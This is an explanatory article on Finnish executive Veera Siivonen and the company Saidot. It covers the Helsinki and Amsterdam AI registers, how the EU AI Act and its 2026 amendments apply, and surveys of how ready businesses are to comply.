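# Veera Siivonen on AI registers, transparency and tools for complying with the EU AI Act

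## Veera Siivonen, Saidot and the EU AI Act

Veera Siivonen (born 1980) is a Finnish business executive. From 2023 to 2025 she was chief commercial officer of Saidot, a Helsinki company that sells software for AI governance. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide how its people may build and use AI. Siivonen now heads digital care at Terveystalo, a Finnish healthcare company.

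Saidot supplied the software for the AI registers that Helsinki and Amsterdam opened in September 2020. An AI register is a public list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with a page describing each one. Since then the company has increasingly focused on businesses that must comply with the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

Siivonen's public record on AI is small, mostly interviews and press statements. Many date from her time at Saidot, when her job was to sell its software. The company's chief executive, Meeri Haataja, has spoken on the same subjects, so it helps to note who said what.

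### Siivonen's career

Siivonen has a master's degree in technology and came to AI from the media business. According to Terveystalo's *Veera Siivonen, CV*, which the company released in December 2025, she worked from 2011 to 2020 at Sanoma, the media group that publishes the daily newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. She started as a project leader in Sanoma's digital unit and became the newspaper's head of strategy and business development in 2014. She ran its marketing from 2017. In 2019 she took her last post at Sanoma, as vice president for portfolio development and marketing in its news and feature division.

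In 2020 she moved to Terveystalo as senior vice president for marketing, brand and communications. Terveystalo, a large employer by Finnish standards, reports a workforce of about 14,400 professionals and some 7.2 million customer visits in Finland in 2025. Siivonen took over its consumer business in 2022. A reorganisation that autumn changed the role of that business, and she decided to leave, as Terveystalo (2022) told the stock exchange on 14 October. She joined Saidot in 2023.

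She was therefore at Terveystalo when the two cities opened their registers, and no known source says she helped build them. About three years later, she joined the company that had built the registers and took charge of its sales.

Her later title is easy to misread. The CV lists her as "Co-founder and CCO" of Saidot for 2023–2025, but Saidot dates from 2018, when she was running marketing at Helsingin Sanomat. Reporting on Saidot's 2023 funding round, ArcticStartup quoted her as "Chief Commercial Officer and Partner" and Haataja as "CEO and Founder". The stock exchange release that accompanied the CV, Terveystalo's *Veera Siivonen appointed Senior Vice President of Digital Care* (2025), describes her only as Saidot's chief commercial officer since 2023.

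Haataja's title has varied too. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, already listed her as "CEO and Co-Founder" around 2021, before Siivonen arrived, so the "co-" cannot refer to Siivonen. Start-ups sometimes give a founder's title to a partner who joins late and takes a large role. This is the most likely explanation for Siivonen's title, but it is a guess. "Co-founder" describes her standing in the company in its later years and is not evidence that she was there at the start.

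In 2025 Siivonen joined the board of Vincit, a Finnish technology company, and on 19 December Terveystalo announced her return as Senior Vice President of Digital Care. She sits on the executive team and reports to the chief executive, Ville Iho. Her organisation runs digital doctor and nurse services, digital occupational health, the customer service centre and what the company calls "AI Care solutions", and it directs customers to the right service.

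Her known remarks on AI since then concern healthcare. In the December release, she said she expected rapid progress in AI to create new opportunities to improve healthcare and make it more efficient, while taking account of its particular features. In Terveystalo's *This is how technology is revolutionizing healthcare*, an undated article that appears to come from the first half of 2026, she argued that AI can spot a client's need for care sooner and guide them to the right service, so clients don't need to know in advance which service they want. She also said that when AI compiles patient data or helps with paperwork, doctors have more time for patients and spend less time on the screen.

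Siivonen came close to her old field once in the article, when she described a chat service that could present patients' medical histories to them in an understandable way and said Terveystalo implements this so that the data does not become training data for "global AI models". The article promotes her employer's occupational health business, and she does not discuss the AI Act or public registers in it.

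### Saidot

Haataja built Saidot after a career in corporate data work. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she began as a data scientist in telecommunications, spent years at the consultancy Accenture, and then led AI strategy at OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company. There she also led the implementation of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. As chair of the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, she persuaded more than 70 organisations to commit to the ethical use of AI. The programme delivered its final report in March 2019. She has led Saidot since it was founded, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of ethical AI platforms, still listed her as chief executive in September 2026.

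In its early years, Saidot focused mainly on openness. A profile of Haataja on Nordtalks describes Saidot as a platform for teams that want to make their AI transparent and explainable and to discuss it with their stakeholders. Amsterdam and Helsinki used the platform to run their AI registers, according to the profile. Saidot also worked for Helsinki as a subcontractor in the summer of 2021, when the Berkman Klein Center ran a joint project with the city's education division.

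By the time Siivonen joined, Saidot was presenting itself to a wider market. It raised €1.75 million in its seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. AIN.UA, a technology news site, dated the round to October 2023 and reported €1.5 million from a round led by the investment firms Crowberry Capital and Ventic, plus €250,000 from Business Finland, the Finnish state's innovation funding agency. ArcticStartup included the €250,000 in the round's total. Saidot planned to use the money to expand in Europe, develop tools for evaluating generative AI systems and making them safer, and help customers meet regulatory requirements. Its clients already included the Scottish Government and the consultancy Deloitte. Siivonen said the company aimed to become "the go-to partner for AI governance and alignment".

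The sum is small for a company with such ambitions. Saidot has since reached many of its prospective customers through larger partners. In November 2024 it announced that its platform would connect to Microsoft's Azure AI services, with Siivonen as the media contact. In March 2025 the Finnish consultancy Miltton (2025) announced a partnership with Saidot aimed at Miltton's client companies. In 2026, after Siivonen had left, the technology services firm Vivicta partnered with Saidot to sell AI governance to Nordic organisations.

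Saidot's description of itself has changed accordingly. Numeum's *Saidot*, the company's entry on the website of a French digital industry association, lists customers in financial services, telecoms, healthcare and the public sector. They use its platform to build AI inventories, manage risks and meet requirements such as those of the AI Act. An AI inventory is an organisation's internal list of its AI systems, models and datasets, which it need not publish. A bank's inventory may contain much of the same information as a city's public register, but it is meant for the bank's managers, lawyers and auditors, and any regulator who asks to see it, rather than for residents.

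### What the EU AI Act requires

Much of this demand comes from the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to the risk they pose. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, which include large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

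The EU AI Act bans practices at the top of the scale outright. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which is new, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

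The next category is high-risk AI systems, which the Act permits but subjects to its strictest duties. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, or deciding who gets a loan. Or, under Annex I, it may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Because classification depends mostly on what a system is for, the same underlying model can be high-risk in a recruitment tool and almost unregulated in a spam filter.

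Below that level the Act mostly requires transparency. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that, under Article 50(2), those who make generative systems must add a machine-readable mark to synthetic audio, images, video and text to show that AI generated or manipulated them. The Commission considers that the great majority of AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act leaves these largely unregulated.

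General-purpose models have their own rules, because nobody can know in advance every way customers will use them. Their makers must, among other things, document each model and give information to the companies that build on it. The Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice as a practical way to comply. According to the Parliament's briefing, however, following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, unlike following an official EU standard.

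The AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's guide, shortens this to developers and users, which is convenient but a little too simple. A city that commissions a system from a contractor and launches it under the city's own name can be a provider even if it wrote none of the code. A company can also be both. Terveystalo develops its own software, so if it builds an AI system and uses it in its own clinics, it may well have duties in each role.

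Providers have most of the obligations for high-risk systems. They must manage risks and quality, look for and correct harmful biases, put the system through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), and monitor it once it is in use. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system's performance. The Act also requires the Commission to set up an EU database of high-risk systems, which loosely resembles the city registers.

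The new ban on sexual deepfakes, introduced by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows how the division works. A provider breaks the law by releasing a system intended to produce such material, or by releasing one without reasonable safety measures when that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A company that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertising does not break this rule, even though the generator's provider may have.

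### The timetable as of December 2026

The same regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's implementation dates. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the Omnibus itself.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the first eight bans |
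| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
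| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses by sixteen months, less than four weeks before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for regulated products by a year. Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delays, which were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late too.

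The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. According to the Parliament's briefing, one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A company preparing for the high-risk rules today has the text of the law but, in most areas, no agreed technical description of how to comply with it.

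This affects how to read Siivonen's statements from her time at Saidot. While she worked there, customers were preparing for duties then due to begin in August 2026. She left before the date moved, and no high-risk duty took effect while she was selling the software.

The wait may be even longer for cities. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, the exemption is only temporary, and its providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply, almost ten years after Helsinki and Amsterdam began voluntarily publishing their AI registers.

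## How the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers work

Helsinki and Amsterdam opened their AI registers on 28 September 2020, during a European conference on internet policy. Both were test versions, run as public websites on Saidot's platform. Helsinki's register had five entries, for four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam's had three, which The Next Web (2020) listed as automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that calculates how likely a home is to be an illegal holiday let.

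The white paper *Public AI Registers* set out the thinking behind the project. Meeri Haataja of Saidot, Linda van de Fliert of the City of Amsterdam and Pasi Rautio of the City of Helsinki wrote it, according to Amsterdam Smart City, an online platform for projects in the Amsterdam region.

### What goes into an entry

In their summary of the white paper, the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki describe a register as a standard, searchable way to document the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm, from development until the city dismantles it. They propose eight fields: purpose and impacts, accountability, datasets, data processing, non-discrimination, human oversight, risks and the measures that reduce them, and explainability (how far people can understand why a system produced a particular result). The intended readers are residents, independent auditors and anyone taking part in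 public debate.

City staff are supposed to gather this information with their technology suppliers. They often need the suppliers' help, because a city may run a system on software it did not write. For example, according to the City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* entry, the city's Urban Environment Division is responsible for the chatbot, which answers parking questions, and IBM supplies the underlying software from a data centre in Frankfurt. City employees wrote the sample questions that trained the chatbot, and they read the conversation logs to find answers that need improving.

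In 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi approved of the partnership with Saidot because city administrators know their own services well but often lack the technical expertise to turn that knowledge into something the public can use. It is unclear who approves each entry. VentureBeat reported at launch that each one gave the name, department and contact details of the person responsible for the algorithm. Being responsible for the algorithm is different from checking the entry's text, and nothing in the entries indicates that anyone outside the department checked the text before publication.

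The result is a public page in layers. Helsinki puts a short overview at the top, followed by contact details and then sections on data, oversight and risk that readers can open. At the bottom, it asks whether the information was useful. Helsinki explains that its parking chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English but cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may make it harder for non-native speakers to use. It also warns that the chatbot could give wrong advice that leads someone to park illegally, and tells drivers how to make a claim over the resulting fee.

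### An example: Amsterdam's holiday-let algorithm

The parking chatbot is fairly harmless. Amsterdam's algorithm for holiday lets is a harder test because it influenced whose homes the city investigated first. Its entry is now in the Dutch government's national register, and the city last edited it in September 2025.

According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, Amsterdam residents may let their homes to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. The algorithm ran only when a neighbour or a rental platform reported a suspicious rental. It estimated the risk that the home was being let illegally, and staff investigated the most likely cases first.

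The system used a random forest, which builds many decision trees from past cases and averages their results. A second technique, SHAP, calculated how much each piece of information raised or lowered the score, so that the employee could see the reasons for it. Officials still had to investigate and discuss the case, and visit the property, before anyone could decide that a rental was illegal.

The table compares the current entry with the eight fields in the white paper.

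| Field | What a resident can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | The algorithm ranked reports so that the city could use its limited staff efficiently | How many reports it ranked and how many illegal lets it helped to find |
| Accountability | A shared e-mail address for questions about the city's algorithms | The name of a responsible official |
| Datasets | Names, birth dates and moving dates of occupants; details of the building; five years of holiday-let cases | Which of these details affected the score most |
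| Data processing | The type of model and how the city tried to stop it from fitting past cases too closely | Any figure for accuracy |
| Non-discrimination | Nothing; the page has no such heading | Whether some groups of residents received higher scores than others |
| Human oversight | Staff made the decisions, attended a workshop on the risks of algorithms and had a colleague who monitored the system | How often staff departed from the ranking |
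| Risks | A report could move up or down the queue because of the algorithm; the city planned a pilot to test reliability | The results of the pilot |
| Explainability | Employees could see the reasons for each score | Any way for the occupants to see them |

The entry describes well how the system worked but gives almost no information about how well it performed. A resident at a reported address could not use the entry to find out whether the algorithm had scored their home, or how to object. The city marks the system as "out of use" without giving a date or a reason. It also left the "considerations" field blank, where it could have explained why it thought the algorithm was worth using.

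The missing heading on non-discrimination seems to have been in the original. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, interviewed the Amsterdam team at the launch and reported that the register covered how each system complied with non-discrimination law.

Amsterdam's parking entry explains more clearly how to object. Scanning cars check number plates in more than 190,000 parking spaces, and an inspector reviews the photographs before the city issues a fine. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Tax enforcement*, the city admits that both the algorithm and the inspector might misread a plate. It tells drivers they have six weeks to object and where they can see the photographs online. The difference probably comes from the law rather than the register. A fine is a formal decision that its recipient can challenge, while a place in an investigator's queue usually is not, even though the algorithm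 may have more influence over the queue.

### The argument over the registers

Floridi welcomed the project within a month of the launch. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, he praised the cities for presenting AI as ordinary technology that helps with parking and repairs, and he thought other cities could easily copy them. He argued that the registers would influence what cities did with AI even if nobody checked them, because someone might. But he doubted that openness alone would build trust. He wanted feedback to have "real teeth" and residents to take part while a city was still planning a system.

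Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute and Fieke Jansen of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab were much less impressed. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), they called the registers a laudable first step but objected that the cities chose what to include and had mostly chosen uncontentious systems. Neither register covered policing or welfare, where Dutch authorities had recently done serious harm with algorithms. A court had stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that listed people who might be committing benefit or housing fraud. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

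They also found gaps in the entries for systems that Amsterdam did list. The parking entry covered the city's own scanning cars but not the commercial ones on the same streets. Another entry described an experiment in crowd monitoring but did not mention that the police had tested facial recognition in the same locations. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage, including the one on crowd monitoring, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why.

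They replied to Floridi's point about watching that transparency often fails to hold powerful institutions to account, and that when it does work, it depends on a few overstretched experts, campaigners and journalists. They feared that the registers would become "ethics theater", a show of safeguards that offers little protection and makes it harder to ask whether a city should use AI at all.

Cath and Jansen were right that the registers were voluntary, and this is still true of the Dutch national register. They were less fair about the choice of systems, since an algorithm that uses people's birth dates and moving history to rank them for investigation is contentious. When the city was testing it in February 2020, Dutch News' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020) discussed it alongside the SyRI ruling. Amsterdam's chief technology officer, Ger Baron, told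 Silicon Canals that the city had picked three highly visible uses to begin with and intended to add every algorithm it used.

Some of the most sensitive systems are now listed, which Cath and Jansen had also thought unlikely. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page includes Smart Check, a discontinued tool that helped staff decide which applications for income support to investigate. It also lists a form that can award a benefit automatically and a system that compares faces to catch people registering under someone else's identity. Amsterdam keeps many discontinued systems on the list, marked as out of use, so they are less likely to disappear from it as the crowd monitor did.

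These entries vary in quality. On a version of the page from after September 2025, the city labelled 32 of 61 algorithms "impactful" but named no impact assessment for 11 of those 32, including the face comparison system.

Neither the cities nor Saidot appears to have replied directly to Cath and Jansen, but Dutch officials now concede part of their argument. Cath and Jansen had already found that Amsterdam's staff knew the register's limits. In Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, called registration "just the starting point" for discussing safeguards, risks and whether to stop using certain systems. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, argued that without transparency people cannot effectively challenge decisions that go wrong. The officials'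 case for registers is more modest than Floridi's, because someone still has to read the entry and act on it.

### From city registers to national ones

The Dutch government launched its national Algorithm Register in 2022. Amsterdam merged the register it had opened with Saidot into the national one on 1 January 2025, partly to save money. Whether Amsterdam still uses Saidot's software internally is not public.

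Amsterdam had 69 entries by June 2026, up from three at the launch in 2020. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), Utrecht had 45 and The Hague 43. Across the country, 513 organisations had joined and the register contained 1,450 descriptions, about 400 more than in July 2025.

Registration is still voluntary. Parliament had asked whether the government should make it a legal duty, and in September 2025 the state secretary for the interior answered that it was too early. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he wrote that he preferred to develop standards for government AI that independent auditors could check. He also asked the government's audit service to examine the register's quality and completeness. Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, quoted a director of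 their national association who opposed a registration duty but admitted that many municipalities were doing nothing.

The results are patchy. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined by June 2026 but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) described entries in the register as incomplete and algorithms that authorities buy from suppliers as a blind spot. The model in the 2020 white paper relied on cities and suppliers producing the information together, and this seems to be one of the places where it fails.

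The benefits office, which pays the childcare benefit at the centre of the 2021 scandal, is a worse example. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of that benefit and offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. The Dutch Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that staff who look for abuse could also read the notes from the conversations in which parents were helped. On 5 December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on the newspaper de Volkskrant. The finance ministry had told parliament in a 2025 letter, available through the government's official publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, that the office would publish its algorithms during 2026.

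*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) sums up earlier studies that found similar problems in other registers, including one study that covered 72 countries. Registers generally have fields for the same basic description of a system, but rarely for appeals, risks or evaluation by outsiders. Studies of Dutch organisations found that they disclosed selectively and managed their registers in very different ways. In one case, the register entry gave no indication that people had wrongly lost benefits.

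An entry can be more informative than this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines how an unnamed Dutch municipality describes a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The municipality's entry covers the data, the caseworker's discretion over the final decision, the legal articles the software applies and the complaints procedure. Someone refused a benefit could use this information.

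There is little evidence on who reads the registers. Baron hoped to reach the thousands of people who work in Amsterdam's technology industry, and never expected the whole city to look. The state secretary wrote in 2025 that the national register was meant mainly for citizens but was increasingly used by public authorities, regulators and academics. If so, Cath and Jansen were probably right that scrutiny would come from specialists.

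Helsinki has kept its own register, which has grown far less than Amsterdam's. In September 2026 the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* listed nine systems, eight of them chatbots, one of which is no longer in use. The ninth is the library system from the launch, which Helsinki introduced in May 2019. The city still describes it as in its deployment phase, so nobody seems to have updated that text for years.

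In *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the City of Helsinki nevertheless calls the register a window to all the AI systems it is currently using. This is hard to believe of an organisation its size. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes Rautio, one of the white paper's authors, as saying that almost 40,000 people work for the city, in a discussion of how difficult it is to decide which systems belong in a register. Helsinki's pages do not name the company behind the register software, so it is unclear whether the city still uses Saidot.

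The idea has spread widely. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites counts of 69 active registers worldwide by 2024 and 34 in the EU. Scotland has a public AI register, and the Scottish Government was a Saidot client by 2023. Finland's national benefits agency, Kela (2026), published its own register in February. Canada's government released a trial federal register in November 2025 and asked the public what the final version should contain, as the legal scholar Teresa Scassa describes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*.

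### The EU database

The AI Act goes further by making registration compulsory for some systems. Article 71 requires an EU database, which covers the high-risk uses in Annex III but not AI in regulated products. Providers must register themselves and their systems before putting the systems on the market. Public authorities that deploy such a system must also register their use of it.

Private deployers have no such duty. If a bank buys a credit scoring system, its developer must register the system, but the bank does not have to register its use. During the negotiations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2023) pressed for a stricter rule requiring every user of a high-risk system to register each use before starting. This would have made the database more like the city registers, where residents can see what a particular organisation is doing.

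According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section of the database that is closed to the public. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, will go into national registers instead.

The database therefore addresses only part of Cath and Jansen's criticism. An AI system that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits is high-risk under Annex III, so a city that uses one will have to register it publicly, but the public won't be able to see the entries for police systems. Many of the systems in the city registers will probably never appear in the database, because a library chatbot or a parking scanner is unlikely to count as high-risk. A city that wants residents to know about those systems will still need its own register.

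The 2026 amendments to the Act also delay the database's usefulness. It is unlikely to offer residents much before December 2027, and they may have to wait until 2030 for information on older systems that public authorities already use.

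## Her arguments about AI risk, transparency and the AI Act

Almost all of Siivonen's published remarks on AI policy date from 2024, when the European Parliament passed the AI Act and it entered into force. She made them on Saidot's behalf, in press releases, comments to trade journalists and one interview. On 11 March that year she also spoke at SXSW, a technology and culture festival in Texas. SXSW's *Veera Siivonen* page lists the hour-long slot under Future Media Hubs. No recording or transcript seems to be public. Peter Green, who heard the talk and later interviewed her for Nordic Startup News' *The Slush Chronicles*, recalled only that it dealt with AI governance and the AI Act.

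### The six-fingered gloves

In October 2024 Saidot sent gloves with six fingers to at least nine people with influence over AI. Image generators were notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers, and the company used the extra finger to symbolize risks in AI models that people easily miss.

Saidot gave each of the four most famous recipients some praise and a reminder. It credited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with holding back the video generator Sora until it was safer, and asked him to work with others on aligning AI with human values. It praised Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, for the AI Act, and urged her to apply it in a way that supported innovation. It credited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with investing in open-source models and reminded him about where their training data comes from. The actress Scarlett Johansson had objected when OpenAI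 gave ChatGPT a voice very like her own, and her gloves stood for everyone's right to their voice and likeness.

Saidot also sent gloves to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and to Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician who was about to become an EU commissioner. The heads of the AI company Hugging Face and the payments company Klarna received them too, as did Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford.

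The campaign warned that AI can produce biased results, for example in recruitment, that it can make things up, and that people may infringe copyright without realising it if they use a model trained on copyrighted material. Saidot described the copyright risk as a danger to users, who include its own customers, more than to the artists and writers whose work was used in training.

Siivonen argued that AI was changing too quickly for anyone to foresee all its effects and dangers. She said everyone should understand that it brings significant risks as well as progress, because it could profoundly affect people's lives. The gloves, she said, would make these concerns "more tangible and understandable for all". In the same release, Haataja acknowledged that people often compare AI systems to a black box, but said this was no excuse for leaving well-known problems unsolved.

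The campaign fits Haataja's argument better than Siivonen's. All three risks were familiar by 2024, and a company can act on each of them, for example by testing a recruitment tool for bias before using it. If nobody can foresee what AI will do next, a list of known problems offers limited protection, and organisations must keep checking their systems for as long as they use them. Saidot did call for governance throughout a product's life. It also sells software for that purpose, and TNW's *6-fingered gloves sent to Sam Altman and EU leaders* (2024) pointed out that the company had recommended its own platform as part of the campaign.

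Siivonen's kind of openness concerns the risks of AI in general, while the city registers describe what particular systems do. Someone who learns from the gloves that chatbots invent facts may be more careful with all chatbots, but still won't know which department runs Helsinki's parking chatbot. The two can complement each other, since a register entry is more useful to a reader who already has some idea of what can go wrong.

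Siivonen does not seem to have argued publicly for AI registers. She does not mention them in any of her known remarks, though she may have discussed them in talks or in the Finnish press. This is a little surprising, since she was an executive of the company that supplied the registers' software. But her job was to find customers, increasingly among businesses, and a business usually wants an internal inventory rather than a public list.

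### Clear rules as a help to business

Siivonen argued most fully for regulation in comments on Britain. On 10 May 2024 the House of Lords gave a third reading to an AI bill drafted by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. It would have created an AI Authority to ensure that existing regulators took proper account of AI, but it lapsed when Parliament closed for that summer's general election.

She called the bill timely and criticised the government's "light touch" approach. She told Verdict, a business technology magazine, that without clear regulations companies did not know how to proceed safely. This could create a "regulatory vacuum" that left consumers unprotected and industries unsure what compliance meant. A well-defined framework would provide "clarity and stability that can drive sustainable innovation". According to IT Brief UK's *Third reading of UK AI bill takes place in House of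 Lords* (2024), she also thought clear rules would help employees learn to manage the risks of AI, which they need to do before a company can make full use of the technology.

Ministers disagreed. They thought it was too early to legislate and that the regulators of each sector were best placed to deal with AI.

Siivonen's argument depends on the law being clear, and in the EU it has often been unclear. In Deloitte Legal's *Deloitte Survey* of 500 managers in Germany in 2024, 39% expected the AI Act to bring more legal certainty and about 35% did not. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, found that companies generally supported risk-based regulation but struggled to work out whether their own systems were high-risk. The EU's late postponement of the high-risk rules has not given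 companies much stability either.

An imperfect law may still be more useful to a company than none, which is a weaker claim than Siivonen's but easier to defend. Till Contzen, a partner at Deloitte Legal, suspected that lawmakers had left some of the Act's rules unclear on purpose, but he preferred them to having no rules, when companies can only guess at the limits. Williams (2025), in *UK firms overconfident on EU AI Act as fines mount*, quotes a product manager at the engineering company Bosch who also welcomed the Act, because boundaries help his team to innovate.

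### Saidot's survey of business leaders

In 2024 Saidot surveyed 500 business leaders in the UK, France, Germany and the Netherlands whose companies were already using AI. According to MSP Channel's *EU AI Act seen as a positive move*, 62% felt positive about the Act. Sixty per cent thought it would help set standards and ensure fair use of AI, and 43% thought it would reduce the risk of deploying it. A third had no concerns. The most common concern, raised by 31% of all respondents, was that the Act would favour large technology companies, while 29% found it too confusing and 18% said it would stifle innovation.

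They were less sure about their own preparations. About 27% of the companies had not started, 30% of the leaders said they lacked the necessary skills, and 61% did not know enough about the law to start working towards compliance. Yet 68% expected to comply within 12 months. If Saidot asked everyone both questions, at least 29% of the leaders expected to comply within a year even though they did not know enough about the law to start.

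Siivonen did not address this contradiction in her published comments. She called the Act a landmark and a possible model for other regions, and said that "a lot of uncertainty remains for businesses". She hoped that the European Parliament's vote would give them a clearer idea of what to expect. In the meantime, she said, businesses would need to set up responsible governance processes while keeping up with advances in AI.

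TechRadar's *AI governance a priority for UK business leaders in run-up to elections* covered Britain separately because an election was coming. It reported that 47% of the British leaders had made AI governance their main priority for the year, compared with an average of 39% in the EU countries. Two-thirds recognised that the Act was relevant to them even though the UK had left the EU. TechRadar called the study "relatively small", and the national figures are based on even fewer people because the 500 respondents were spread across four countries.

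The larger problem is that Saidot paid for the survey and sells compliance software, so it benefits if business leaders like the law and also if they feel unprepared for it. It surveyed only companies that use AI, which had more reason than most to know about the Act. Neither MSP Channel nor TechRadar printed the questions or explained how Saidot found its respondents.

Most of the other surveys have similar weaknesses. Deloitte sells advice on the Act and was already a Saidot client. Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm, assessed its own clients. Williams reported on a survey for Conga, which sells contract management software. Vienna.at reported on one by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle. The industry association Bitkom, whose figures appear in Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*, represents Germany's digital companies. KVK,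 the Dutch chamber of commerce, has less to gain from the result.

| Survey | Who answered | How prepared they were |
|---|---|---|
| Saidot, 2024 | 500 leaders at companies using AI, four countries | 27% had not started |
| Bitkom, 2024 (Silicon.eu) | 602 German companies | 24% had engaged with the Act, 3% in depth; another 24% had not heard of it |
| Deloitte, 2024 (Deloitte Legal) | 500 managers in Germany who deal with the subject | 49% had not prepared intensively |
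| KVK, June 2025 | 651 Dutch entrepreneurs, including the self-employed | 2–3% were actively preparing; half did not know the law |
| CRIF, EY and Business Circle, about mid-2025 (Vienna.at) | Companies using AI | 64% had done little or nothing |
| Conga, September 2025 (Williams) | 1,501 decision-makers in the UK, Germany and France | 89%, 82% and 68% respectively believed they were ready |
| Vision Compliance, April 2026 | The firm's own clients | 78% were unprepared |

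These figures do not form a trend, because each survey asked different people different questions. Leaders who rate their own companies tend to be confident. In the Conga survey, 89% of the British respondents thought their organisations were ready for the Act, though 18% did not know whether their contract and quoting systems already contained AI. An outside adviser inspecting similar companies finds more gaps, but also has a reason to look for them.

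KVK's figures may be the least worrying, although they look alarming. Only three in ten of the Dutch entrepreneurs used tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and KVK notes that a small business using them usually has only minor duties. A self-employed designer who has never heard of the AI Act may have little to prepare. The 64% in the CRIF survey are harder to excuse, because 73% of the companies surveyed thought their AI systems needed substantial changes.

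Opinions of the law vary just as much. In Deloitte's survey, 52% of managers expected the Act to restrict their opportunities to innovate with AI and fewer than 19% expected it to improve them. Saidot's finding that almost two-thirds of leaders felt positive is therefore a poor guide to European business as a whole. Nobody seems to have checked whether the 68% who expected to comply within a year did so. They were probably too optimistic, at least about high-risk systems, because the technical standards they needed did not exist a year later.

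### The Slush interview

Siivonen made her most detailed comments on the Act in November 2024 at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki. Green asked her much the same questions he had asked Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament. The printed answers are only a few sentences long and read like notes, so some of the wording may be Green's.

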